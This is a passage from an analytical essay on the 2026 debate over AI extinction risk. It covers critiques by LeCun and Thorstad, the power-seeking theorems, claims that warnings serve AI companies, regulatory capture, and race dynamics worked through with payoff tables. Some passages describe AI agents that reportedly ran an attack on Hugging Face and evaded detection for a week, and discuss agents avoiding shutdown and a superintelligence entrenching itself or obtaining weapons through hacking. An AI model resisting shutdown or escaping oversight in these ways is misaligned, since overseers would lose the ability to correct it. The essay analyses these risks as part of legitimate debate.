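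They also admit in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. So their view can still hold if AI achieves high scores and leads to impressive products, but AI that can do AI research would be much stronger evidence against it.

The evidence on that in 2026 is mixed. Amodei says AI has begun to speed up AI research. But an August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* is headed "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". It concerns two case studies described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). The agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers and did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot settle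 much, but they do show that a machine may be excellent at carrying out research and still poor at deciding what a result means. A company that needs people to make that judgment has not fully automated its research.

After the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan presented their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on Substack, suggests that their original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That might explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

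### LeCun on language models and safe objectives

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting the next fragment of text, and LeCun argues that most of what people know about the world does not come from text. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had read. From this visual data, a child learns that objects fall and cups hold water, and learns to predict what will happen if she pushes a cup off a table.

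He also argues that a system producing text piece by piece will accumulate errors. Suppose each piece has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. An answer of 1,000 pieces then has about a 37 percent chance of staying on course (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and an answer of 10,000 pieces has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance. By this reasoning, language models could never do long tasks reliably.

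The calculation is correct, but its assumptions do not fit systems that can check their work. A programmer makes many mistakes in a day and still finishes the program because she runs it, sees what fails and corrects it. AI agents built on language models can do the same. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that they can pursue an aim through many steps in an environment nobody had prepared for them, which counts against the claim that language models cannot plan. It does not show that they understand the physical world as a child does or can do everything people can, and the failed research projects suggest that they still lack some human abilities.

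This part of LeCun's case depends on limits to AI's capabilities, and events have weakened it. It does not rule out human-level AI. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a machine that would learn a model of the world, use it to predict the results of possible actions, and choose the actions with the lowest "cost". If he is right about language models, the danger may come later and from a different design. His own design would fit Carlsmith's description of the systems to worry about, since it plans using a model of the world.

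LeCun answers that the machine's objectives would be safe. Engineers would write part of its cost function and fix that part permanently, so the machine could act only in ways that complied with it. A kitchen robot, for example, might have a rule against moving a knife quickly near a person. He adds that people seek dominance because evolution gave them that drive, and that nobody has to build it into a machine.

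The design has an advantage over present training, because engineers could read the objective they had written, whereas they have to guess what objective a language model has learned. But they would still have to write "do not harm people" in terms of something the machine can detect, and the boat that drove in circles shows how a reasonable-looking measure can fail. The machine would also have to learn to recognise a person, a knife and an injury, and it could learn any of these wrongly. Russell's coffee robot shows that instrumental convergence does not require a drive to dominate. LeCun has described a promising direction for research, but he is more confident that it will work than his demonstrations so far justify.

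### Thorstad on runaway progress

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion, one of the more technical supports for the extinction argument. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that research tends to get harder as it advances. For instance, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

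Whether AI research speeds up or slows down as AI improves depends on whether the researchers' speed grows faster than the difficulty of the research, and nobody reliably knows if it does. Suppose that each time AI doubles in ability it can do research twice as fast, and that the first doubling takes a year. If every doubling needs three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 1.5 years and the third 2.25 years, so progress slows even though research is faster. If every doubling needs only 1.5 times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and on paper an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years.

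Bottlenecks make an intelligence explosion less likely. If half the time in a research project goes to experiments that cannot be hurried, even infinitely fast thinking would only halve its length. Physical limits on chips and energy would eventually stop the process in any case.

One reply is that progress need not follow either curve for long. A burst that multiplied AI's abilities many times and then stopped would not be an explosion in Thorstad's sense, but it could still produce systems that people cannot control. Carlsmith's six premises do not include an explosion. Thorstad's criticism therefore counts most against scenarios in which one system goes from ordinary to all-powerful within days or weeks. His criticism is also consistent with the reports of 2026, since AI could speed up research today and still run into diminishing returns later.

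### Thorstad on the power-seeking theorems

Thorstad's other target is a group of mathematical results that people cite to support instrumental convergence. The best known is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It concerns an agent that moves between situations and receives rewards that depend on which ones it reaches. The agent is optimal, meaning it always finds the way to the highest total reward.

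A small example shows the main idea. An agent can go left and be switched off, or go right and choose among three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes has a random reward, the best one is on the right three times out of four, so the agent avoids being switched off for 75 percent of the possible goals. With 99 outcomes on the right, the figure is 99 percent. The agent has no special wish to survive and goes right because the best outcome is usually there.

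Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that results of this kind fall well short of establishing the danger. The 75 percent in the example is a share of all possible goals, but developers try to instil particular ones, and a developer who rewarded the left turn heavily enough would get an agent that always turned left. The theorem also describes a perfect optimiser, which trained systems are not. Finally, keeping one's options open is much less than taking power away from humanity, as when a student chooses a broad degree without threatening anyone.

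Defenders can reply that the theorem shows what happens if developers do nothing special. Accepting shutdown is a rather unusual property for a goal, so developers must build it in deliberately and check that it has survived training. That is a fair use of the result, but the dispute then depends on how well training works, which the theorem does not cover. Thorstad's point is about what follows from a proof, so no increase in AI's capabilities can weaken it. Experiments on actual systems could make it matter less by providing direct evidence of whether they seek power.

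### Many chances to intervene

One argument is that a catastrophe of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe would require people to make many mistakes in a row. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found this argument mostly in newspapers and interviews, and put it into a stricter form in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In that version, people would have to pass several checkpoints, and could stop at each one, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off.

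Steven Pinker's response to the danger of a doomsday computer is "don't build one." Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive because it would depend on them for electricity, chips and repairs, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Only a fully automated economy would end that dependence, and the world is a long way from having one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that if computers tried to exterminate people, people would notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he thought AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

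Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. They argue that a superintelligence could get resources and weapons by trading and hacking, without waiting for anyone to hand them over. It could also embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great damage.

This reply is persuasive about a system that is already superintelligent, though even that system would have to accomplish all of this. It applies much less to the years before, when a weaker system might try the same things and fail, and its failure would be a warning. The July attack offers some support to both sides. People noticed it, and OpenAI moved to contain its agents. But according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company traced the attack to those agents only on 20 July, a week after it had ended.

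Swoboda and colleagues think it is more promising to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence, but people would have to recognise that the next system would be dangerous, and everyone able to build it would have to hold back. The danger may be hard to recognise, because models have gained abilities that their developers did not foresee, and tools for explaining a model's inner workings can give plausible but false explanations. Experts may not give a clear warning either, since Hinton and LeCun disagree so much that at least one of them must be badly wrong. As a reason to doubt that developers would hold back, Swoboda and colleagues cite the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause that no leading laboratory joined.

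The argument therefore shows that people could prevent a catastrophe. To show that the danger is remote, it would also have to show that they probably will. The argument is strongest if progress is gradual, because people then have time to think at each checkpoint and evidence from the previous one. Faster progress would leave the same checkpoints but give people less time at each.

### Where the premises part

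Koçak and colleagues tried to find out which premises divide critics and believers, who can reach opposite conclusions about the same systems. From the podcast interviews they extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs. For each contradictory pair, they used the language models to identify "root" disagreements, the ones that would remain if the others were settled.

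If people disagreed about everything equally, each kind of premise would account for the same share of the root disagreements as it does of the arguments. It does not:

| Kind of premise | Share of the premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

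The two sides disagree mainly about how the technology works and where it is going, and less about present facts or values. The pessimists' most common scenario, which 12 speakers described, was a misaligned superintelligence pursuing goals that leave no room for people. Ten of the optimists saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others said that AI lacks harmful drives because people design it, whereas humans evolved.

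These figures come from language models sorting what guests on one podcast said, and people do not always state their real reasons. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer many of them. Even so, an earlier project in which experts from both sides argued for months also found that they disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and new ideas to spread quickly among companies, so that nobody keeps a decisive lead. He also expects defences to develop alongside attacks. If a hostile system tries to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant would filter the message, as an email program filters spam. Yampolskiy, by contrast, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complicated software ever written to run without a fault for a century or more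 while it kept changing itself.

Yampolskiy sets a standard that no technology has ever met, and people live safely with plenty of imperfect software because they can repair it. LeCun's position requires only that failures remain repairable. Koçak and colleagues found seven disagreements between the two men, four of which depend on whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Each year of measured progress provides evidence for one man or the other on that question. It is much harder to learn from experience whether a serious failure could be repaired, because the small failures people have recovered from may be a poor guide to a large one.

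## The case that the warnings serve the companies that give them

Some critics say little about how AI works and focus on who gains from the warnings. They make a motive argument, which rejects or discounts a claim because the speaker stands to gain from it. They argue that AI companies profit when people believe AI could cause human extinction.

Critics say the warnings could benefit the companies in several ways. The warnings may advertise the product's power, lead to rules that only large firms can meet, or draw attention away from the harm AI does today. They may also reassure investors and persuade governments to leave supervision to the companies. Alexander, who rejects the whole argument, thinks the version about rules is the most popular.

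The critics also differ on whether anyone is lying. An executive could invent a danger, exaggerate a real one, or sincerely fear one and still benefit from warning about it. Proof that he is sincere would show that he didn't invent the danger, but his company might still profit from his warnings.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In June 2023, a week after the *Statement on AI Risk* appeared, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay that explained such warnings with an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1983 Yandle had written about American laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason for the ban. The ban also closed the legal shops, so bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, quietly profited from it without having to meet the Baptists.

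In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected them from start-ups and from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison explains how people with very different aims can support the same rule, but the Baptists may still be right that AI is dangerous.

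That autumn Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies disliked having open-source rivals and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought the people giving the warnings might be helping the large companies "unintentionally". TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* quotes both men. Evidence that the executives mean what they say would count against Ng's claim of a deliberate plan but hardly against Tan's, because a sincere warning can still help the companies.

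David Sacks directed this argument at Anthropic in 2025. In May he called uncontrollable superintelligence a legitimate worry, but he thought Anthropic was hyping such worries "to a level that there's simply no evidence for", and suspected "an agenda". Five months later he accused the company of fear-mongering. By August 2026 he was attacking a proposed body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks approvingly. Sacks's claim about missing evidence is separate from his suspicion about motive, and it needs an answer whatever Anthropic's agenda may be.

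### How a costly rule can help the firms it binds

In his classic 1971 statement of the theory of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler concluded that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) applies this to AI and adds Mancur Olson's explanation of why the public so often loses. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers one dollar a year and brings each of ten firms $10 million. Each firm will hire a lobbyist to keep its $10 million, but no customer will hire one to save a dollar. Regulators of new technology also tend to lack expertise, and the people who have it often work for the firms.

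Capture can make rules too weak. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010, investigators found that the agency had accepted gifts from oil companies and rubber-stamped inspection reports. Ng and Sacks fear nearly the opposite, a strict rule that hurts a company's rivals more than the company itself.

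Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half. If the start-up had been making a $4 million profit, it would now lose $6 million a year and close. If five such start-ups close, their customers may take their combined $100 million in business to the large company. If 30 percent of that is profit, the large company gains $30 million for an outlay of $10 million, so it benefits from the law even if the tests never find anything.

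This works only if every developer has to pay. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal would aim the law at large developers instead of at particular models or uses. If the law exempts the five start-ups, they survive, and the large company pays its $10 million without gaining customers. But a start-up would lose the exemption once it grew past the threshold, and a market leader may fear a fast-growing rival most.

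A rule that burdens small firms can also be a good rule. Safety certification makes it very expensive to start an aircraft manufacturer, yet few passengers want to abolish it. The example above is a case of capture only if the public gets too little safety for its money. That depends partly on how dangerous AI is, which economics can't settle. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see any costly test as a barrier to competition, even one that people who take the danger seriously may consider well worth the cost.

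Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, is more cautious than Ng. Metcalf notes that researchers, politicians and the public all support safety rules for AI, argues that the field has "enormous potential" for capture, describes the harm that captured rules would do, and criticises several proposed safeguards. The risk of capture is a good reason to write the rules carefully, even if every warning about extinction were sincere and correct.

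There is also evidence that AI companies try to influence regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Birhane works, reports 249 matching cases. Companies lobby hardest around such events, so the count does not show how common this behaviour is at other times. It also does not show whether these attempts changed any laws.

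### Warnings as advertising

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings help sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to. If AI could wipe out civilisation, he jokes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He points out that AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative. Investors will keep paying only if they believe the technology is extraordinary, as a machine that could kill everyone would be. He accepts that the danger may also be real.

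His own research suggests that the pitch is not aimed at ordinary customers. He has studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI, and the ones he describes show it organising book clubs and helping children write fan letters. Companies apparently prefer to make AI look helpful when they advertise to the public. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a salesman whose microwave oven cooks perfectly but has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. Smith would show him out and call the FBI. An investor might react differently, because he can hope to profit from a powerful product even if he would not want to use it himself.

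Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, explains the same effect using "criti-hype", a term from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that feeds on a technology's hype and adds to it. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He thinks their fear gives their companies a reason to exist, which is that careless people will build the technology if careful people don't. "The risk is the justification," he writes. Evidence of danger then becomes a reason to give the careful company more money.

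Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls this kind of publicity "doom trolling". He imagines Ford publishing a slick report that says its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Nobody would accept that from Ford, but most people who read such a report would want the trucks inspected before dismissing it as publicity.

Seymour also argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. He says researchers use the word "goal" to describe a regular pattern in what the model does, then treat the pattern as a cause that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. His warning about loose language is fair, but misalignment does not require inner wishes, and experiments can test whether AI systems behave in ways that resist correction.

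### Investors and inspectors

In late September 2026 the Associated Press asked analysts and former officials what the companies had to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the companies sold shares to the public, and to prepare for a change in the political mood at the midterm elections. He also described a barrier to competition that doesn't depend on new laws. If the largest companies look like the safest choice, investors will give them money and firms such as Nvidia and Google will make deals to supply them with computing power, while smaller rivals will have trouble getting either.

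This partly answers Smith. A warning can damage the reputation of AI in general and still help one company, provided people trust that company more than its competitors.

Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal agency that tests AI models, was concerned that the companies were promising to write their own auditing standards and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from his old agency. He did not know whether these evaluators would be free to investigate thoroughly. Stosz now works for an evaluation laboratory, which would benefit from stricter rules about independence, but his question is still a good one. Andrew Strait, who had recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, added that there are no universal standards for testing AI systems. An evaluator therefore has no agreed test to cite when a company dislikes the result.

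Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe the same strategy in technical work. They argue that privacy tools, evaluation frameworks and alignment methods can serve as "mechanisms of legal influence" as well as their intended purpose. A company that can point to its own safeguards can more easily persuade a government that new rules are unnecessary.

The companies reject this account. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had just paused training of its most advanced models.

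Critics accuse AI companies of wanting to avoid outside rules, and also of wanting strict rules that would burden their rivals. These charges are in tension, because a company trying to burden its rivals would ask for a binding law rather than offer the voluntary promises that might help it escape supervision. Both could still be true of different companies, or of one company that wants a binding law enforced by inspectors it can influence.

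In his second essay on slowing AI, published at the end of November 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, with the government able to block a model's release or even its training. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the conservative American blog Hot Air, treats this as an attempt to put friends in charge, because many AI safety groups have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The proposal would be a poor way to escape supervision, since it would let the government stop Anthropic's own work. It could still lead to regulatory capture if the licensed auditors depended on the company for money, so it matters a great deal who would choose and pay them.

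### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

*Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, likewise told the Associated Press that armies already use AI systems to kill people and that talk of extinction pushes this aside. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of Seymour's essay, lists other problems he thinks people overlook, including fraud, data centres' water and energy use, and employers who hold down wages by threatening to automate jobs. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) adds that exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready.

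If the complaint is right, reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

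Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

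The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

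| Experiment | Rating of present harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Second | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Third | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Third | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

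Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the critics predict. It falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the clearest result, from the first experiment, reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about present harms, the opposite of what the critics predict. Participants in every group also thought present harms more likely than a catastrophe.

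The study's title slightly overstates these results, which show no consistent distraction but do not rule out a small one. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the public has heard these warnings for years.

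More importantly, the participants could rate every danger as serious, whereas newspapers and legislators have to choose among them. A front page has limited space, and a committee that spends a month on superintelligence cannot spend that month on wages or data centres. The experiments therefore cannot show whether either group neglects present harms. To find out, someone would have to count articles, hearings and bills on each subject before and after a wave of warnings such as the one in September 2026.

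In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball also criticises the press. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate because journalists cast its critics as sceptics and assume that the people who build AI know best. Readers could worry about every AI risk equally and still have heard mostly from the industry.

### The same suspicion, different remedies

Critics on the right mostly want less regulation or more competition. Sacks thinks pre-release testing would slow American companies and help China. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, published on the conservative site The Blaze, Wilcox (2026) defends models that anyone can download, because they let small firms avoid paying Anthropic. Dickinson, a law professor, would leave most problems to existing laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, which no AI company helped write.

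On the left, the same suspicion leads to demands for more public control. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* calls for the state to take over the companies. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) considers the collapse of America's public-interest regulators a much deadlier problem than runaway software. Seymour wants people to ask who designs AI systems, who profits from them and who bears the costs.

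People who agree about the companies' motives can still disagree about which of these remedies is best. Nationalisation would remove the private profit, but a government laboratory could also build a system it could not control. Scrapping the rules would help start-ups but also remove checks on the largest companies.

Not everyone who distrusts the companies thinks the danger is exaggerated. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published eight days before Seymour's essay in the same magazine, accepts that AI poses existential risks and argues that managing them means challenging the industry's power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over fears like Coxon's, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's demand for action. He suspects the executives' warnings will protect their companies from the strict limits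 he thinks the danger requires.

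## The case that competition rules out slowing down

People also cite competition as a reason to carry on, whatever they think of the warnings. The race argument holds that restraint is pointless or harmful because rivals will go ahead. Financial Express applies this argument to companies, saying that OpenAI could lose its lead if it spent another six months testing a model while Anthropic and Google continued at full speed. Every company might prefer that the industry slow down, but none wants to do so alone. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, applies the same reasoning to countries. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026).

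Unlike the motive argument, this one accuses nobody of exaggerating, so even people who fully believe the warnings can make it.

### What losing the race might cost

If a careful developer stops building AI, its own systems no longer threaten anybody, but its safety research stops too, and less careful rivals take the lead. If those rivals are careless enough, the world becomes more dangerous. Anthropic's founders reasoned in much this way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that a careful AI company could make the risk lower than it would be without that company.

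The stakes between countries include military power. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, report fears that advanced AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. A country with such a system could attack a nuclear power without fearing retaliation. The economic stakes could be just as large. More than half of the experts in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At that speed, a one-year lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

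Some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, who announced a plan to reach it with more than $53 billion of investment.

The advantage from winning may be smaller than this suggests. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence, and spies might steal any breakthrough within months. But a government that saw even a modest chance of losing its deterrent would be reluctant to stop alone.

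### What Trump, Sacks and Huang said

On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his first essay, President Trump answered in a series of posts. In one, printed in full in TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*, he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". In a later post he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and predicted that AI and data centres would drive economic growth more than oil or the internet had. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*.

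Together the posts present the danger as a hoax that helps China, but whether the danger is real and whether the warnings help China are separate questions. A slower American industry might well help China even if the danger were real, just as competitors benefit when a carmaker recalls cars whose brakes really are faulty.

His slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" even supports part of the case for concern. It implies that AI will be powerful enough to determine which country dominates the world, and a machine that powerful would be very dangerous if its owners could not control it.

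NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity* reports that Trump claimed President Xi had just promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way, but that China's minister of state security had warned a day earlier that AI endangered the country's security. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

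By contrast, David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that he would support any company that found its unreleased models frightening and decided to slow down. But he said it should "stop pretending" that it needed anyone's permission, a suspension of competition law or a system of official approval. In his view, companies already have a reason to be careful because they would be liable for the damage if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

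Liability gives companies a reason to prevent damage they could pay for. That reason is much weaker when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Sacks's advice also does nothing about the problem in the Financial Express example, because a company that slows down voluntarily falls behind those that don't.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia disputed the danger itself, calling the fears "made up". He has also lobbied the White House to let Nvidia sell AI chips to China, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Those sales would be hard to defend if losing the race mattered as much as Bessent says.

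### A worked example

Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence. Each values winning at 1, a win by its rival at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0. If both race, or both slow down, each wins half the time, so the contest is worth 0.6 to each if there is no catastrophe. If one stops and the other races, the racer is certain to win.

| What they do | Risk of catastrophe | Country A expects | Country B expects |
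|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 30% | 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.42 |
| A stops, B races | 15% | 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 |
| Both slow down | 5% | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 | 0.57 |

The race argument is right that A ends up much worse off by stopping alone, with 0.17 instead of 0.42, even though this halves the risk. But both do better than by racing if they both slow down, when each expects 0.57. Either could then do better still by cheating. If B secretly raced while A slowed down, and the risk was again 15 percent, B would expect 0.85.

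Now suppose the risk is 2 percent if both race and 1 percent if both slow down. Each side then expects 0.588 if both race and 0.594 if both slow down. The gain from an agreement falls from 0.15 to 0.006, and few governments would let foreign inspectors into their laboratories for so small a gain. The force of the race argument as advice therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk, which we can't learn from the argument itself.

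The result also depends on how bad it is to lose. If a rival's win is worth 0.8 instead of 0.2, A expects 0.63 when both race at a 30 percent risk and 0.68 when it stops alone. Stopping alone is better than racing whenever a rival's win is worth more than 0.7. How high Americans set that value will depend on whether they expect a Chinese victory to mean subjugation or to leave them living much as before.

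The value assigned to catastrophe matters just as much. A value of 0 implies that human extinction is only slightly worse than losing the race, and few people believe that. At −1, the gain from an agreement rises from 0.15 to 0.40. At −2, A does better by stopping alone than by racing. If the value is low enough, even the difference between a 2 percent and a 1 percent risk would matter, though people disagree about how far small risks can justify large sacrifices.

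Finally, the example assumes that slowing down makes AI much safer. If researchers learned nothing useful in the extra time and the risk stayed at 30 percent, both countries would still expect 0.42 and the agreement would achieve nothing.

### Models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early mathematical model of such a race, in which precautions slow the racers down, so they are tempted to neglect them in order to win. The temptation is greatest when the racers are almost level, because taking slightly fewer precautions can then decide who wins. It can also grow when the racers know a lot about each other's progress.

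Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend this work. Their two countries either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause, and a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. Four situations can result:

- In "Preemption" both countries race, because each fears a rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- In "Trust" each would pause if it were sure the other would too, but would race if it weren't.
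- In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it.
- In "Safe Harmony" both pause, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it even for the winner.

The worked example is a case of Preemption. Setting the payoff for catastrophe at −3 turns it into Safe Harmony, in which each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

The model shows that a pause can be in a country's own interest, which people who make the race argument usually deny. It doesn't show that governments see their interests that way. Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on the risk they perceive. Racing makes sense for a president who believes the danger is a hoax, because he puts the risk near zero. The researchers also concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them are affiliated with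 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Why racing may not bring safety

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing exposes a country to three dangers. It may lose the race, which the United States is not guaranteed to win. It may provoke a war, because governments have attacked rivals they feared were about to gain a decisive advantage. And humanity may lose control of AI, in which case neither side wins.

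War is a danger partly because AI is hard to measure. Each side can count the other's missiles but can only guess how capable its AI is, so both may believe they would win. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would deliberately attack a nuclear power over its data centres, at least while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They worry more about fear and haste in a crisis that began over something else.

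They also judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to get there first could push China into competing. Alibaba's plan is some evidence against their view, but one company's ambition does not amount to a national programme.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds that the winner would have to stop everyone else from continuing, since otherwise they would soon have superintelligence too. Stopping them might mean coercing a nuclear power. The example's value of 1 for winning doesn't include the harm that could result, so it probably makes racing look better than it is.

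### Slowing down without losing the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei accepts much of the race argument but still wants to slow down. He proposes that each company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

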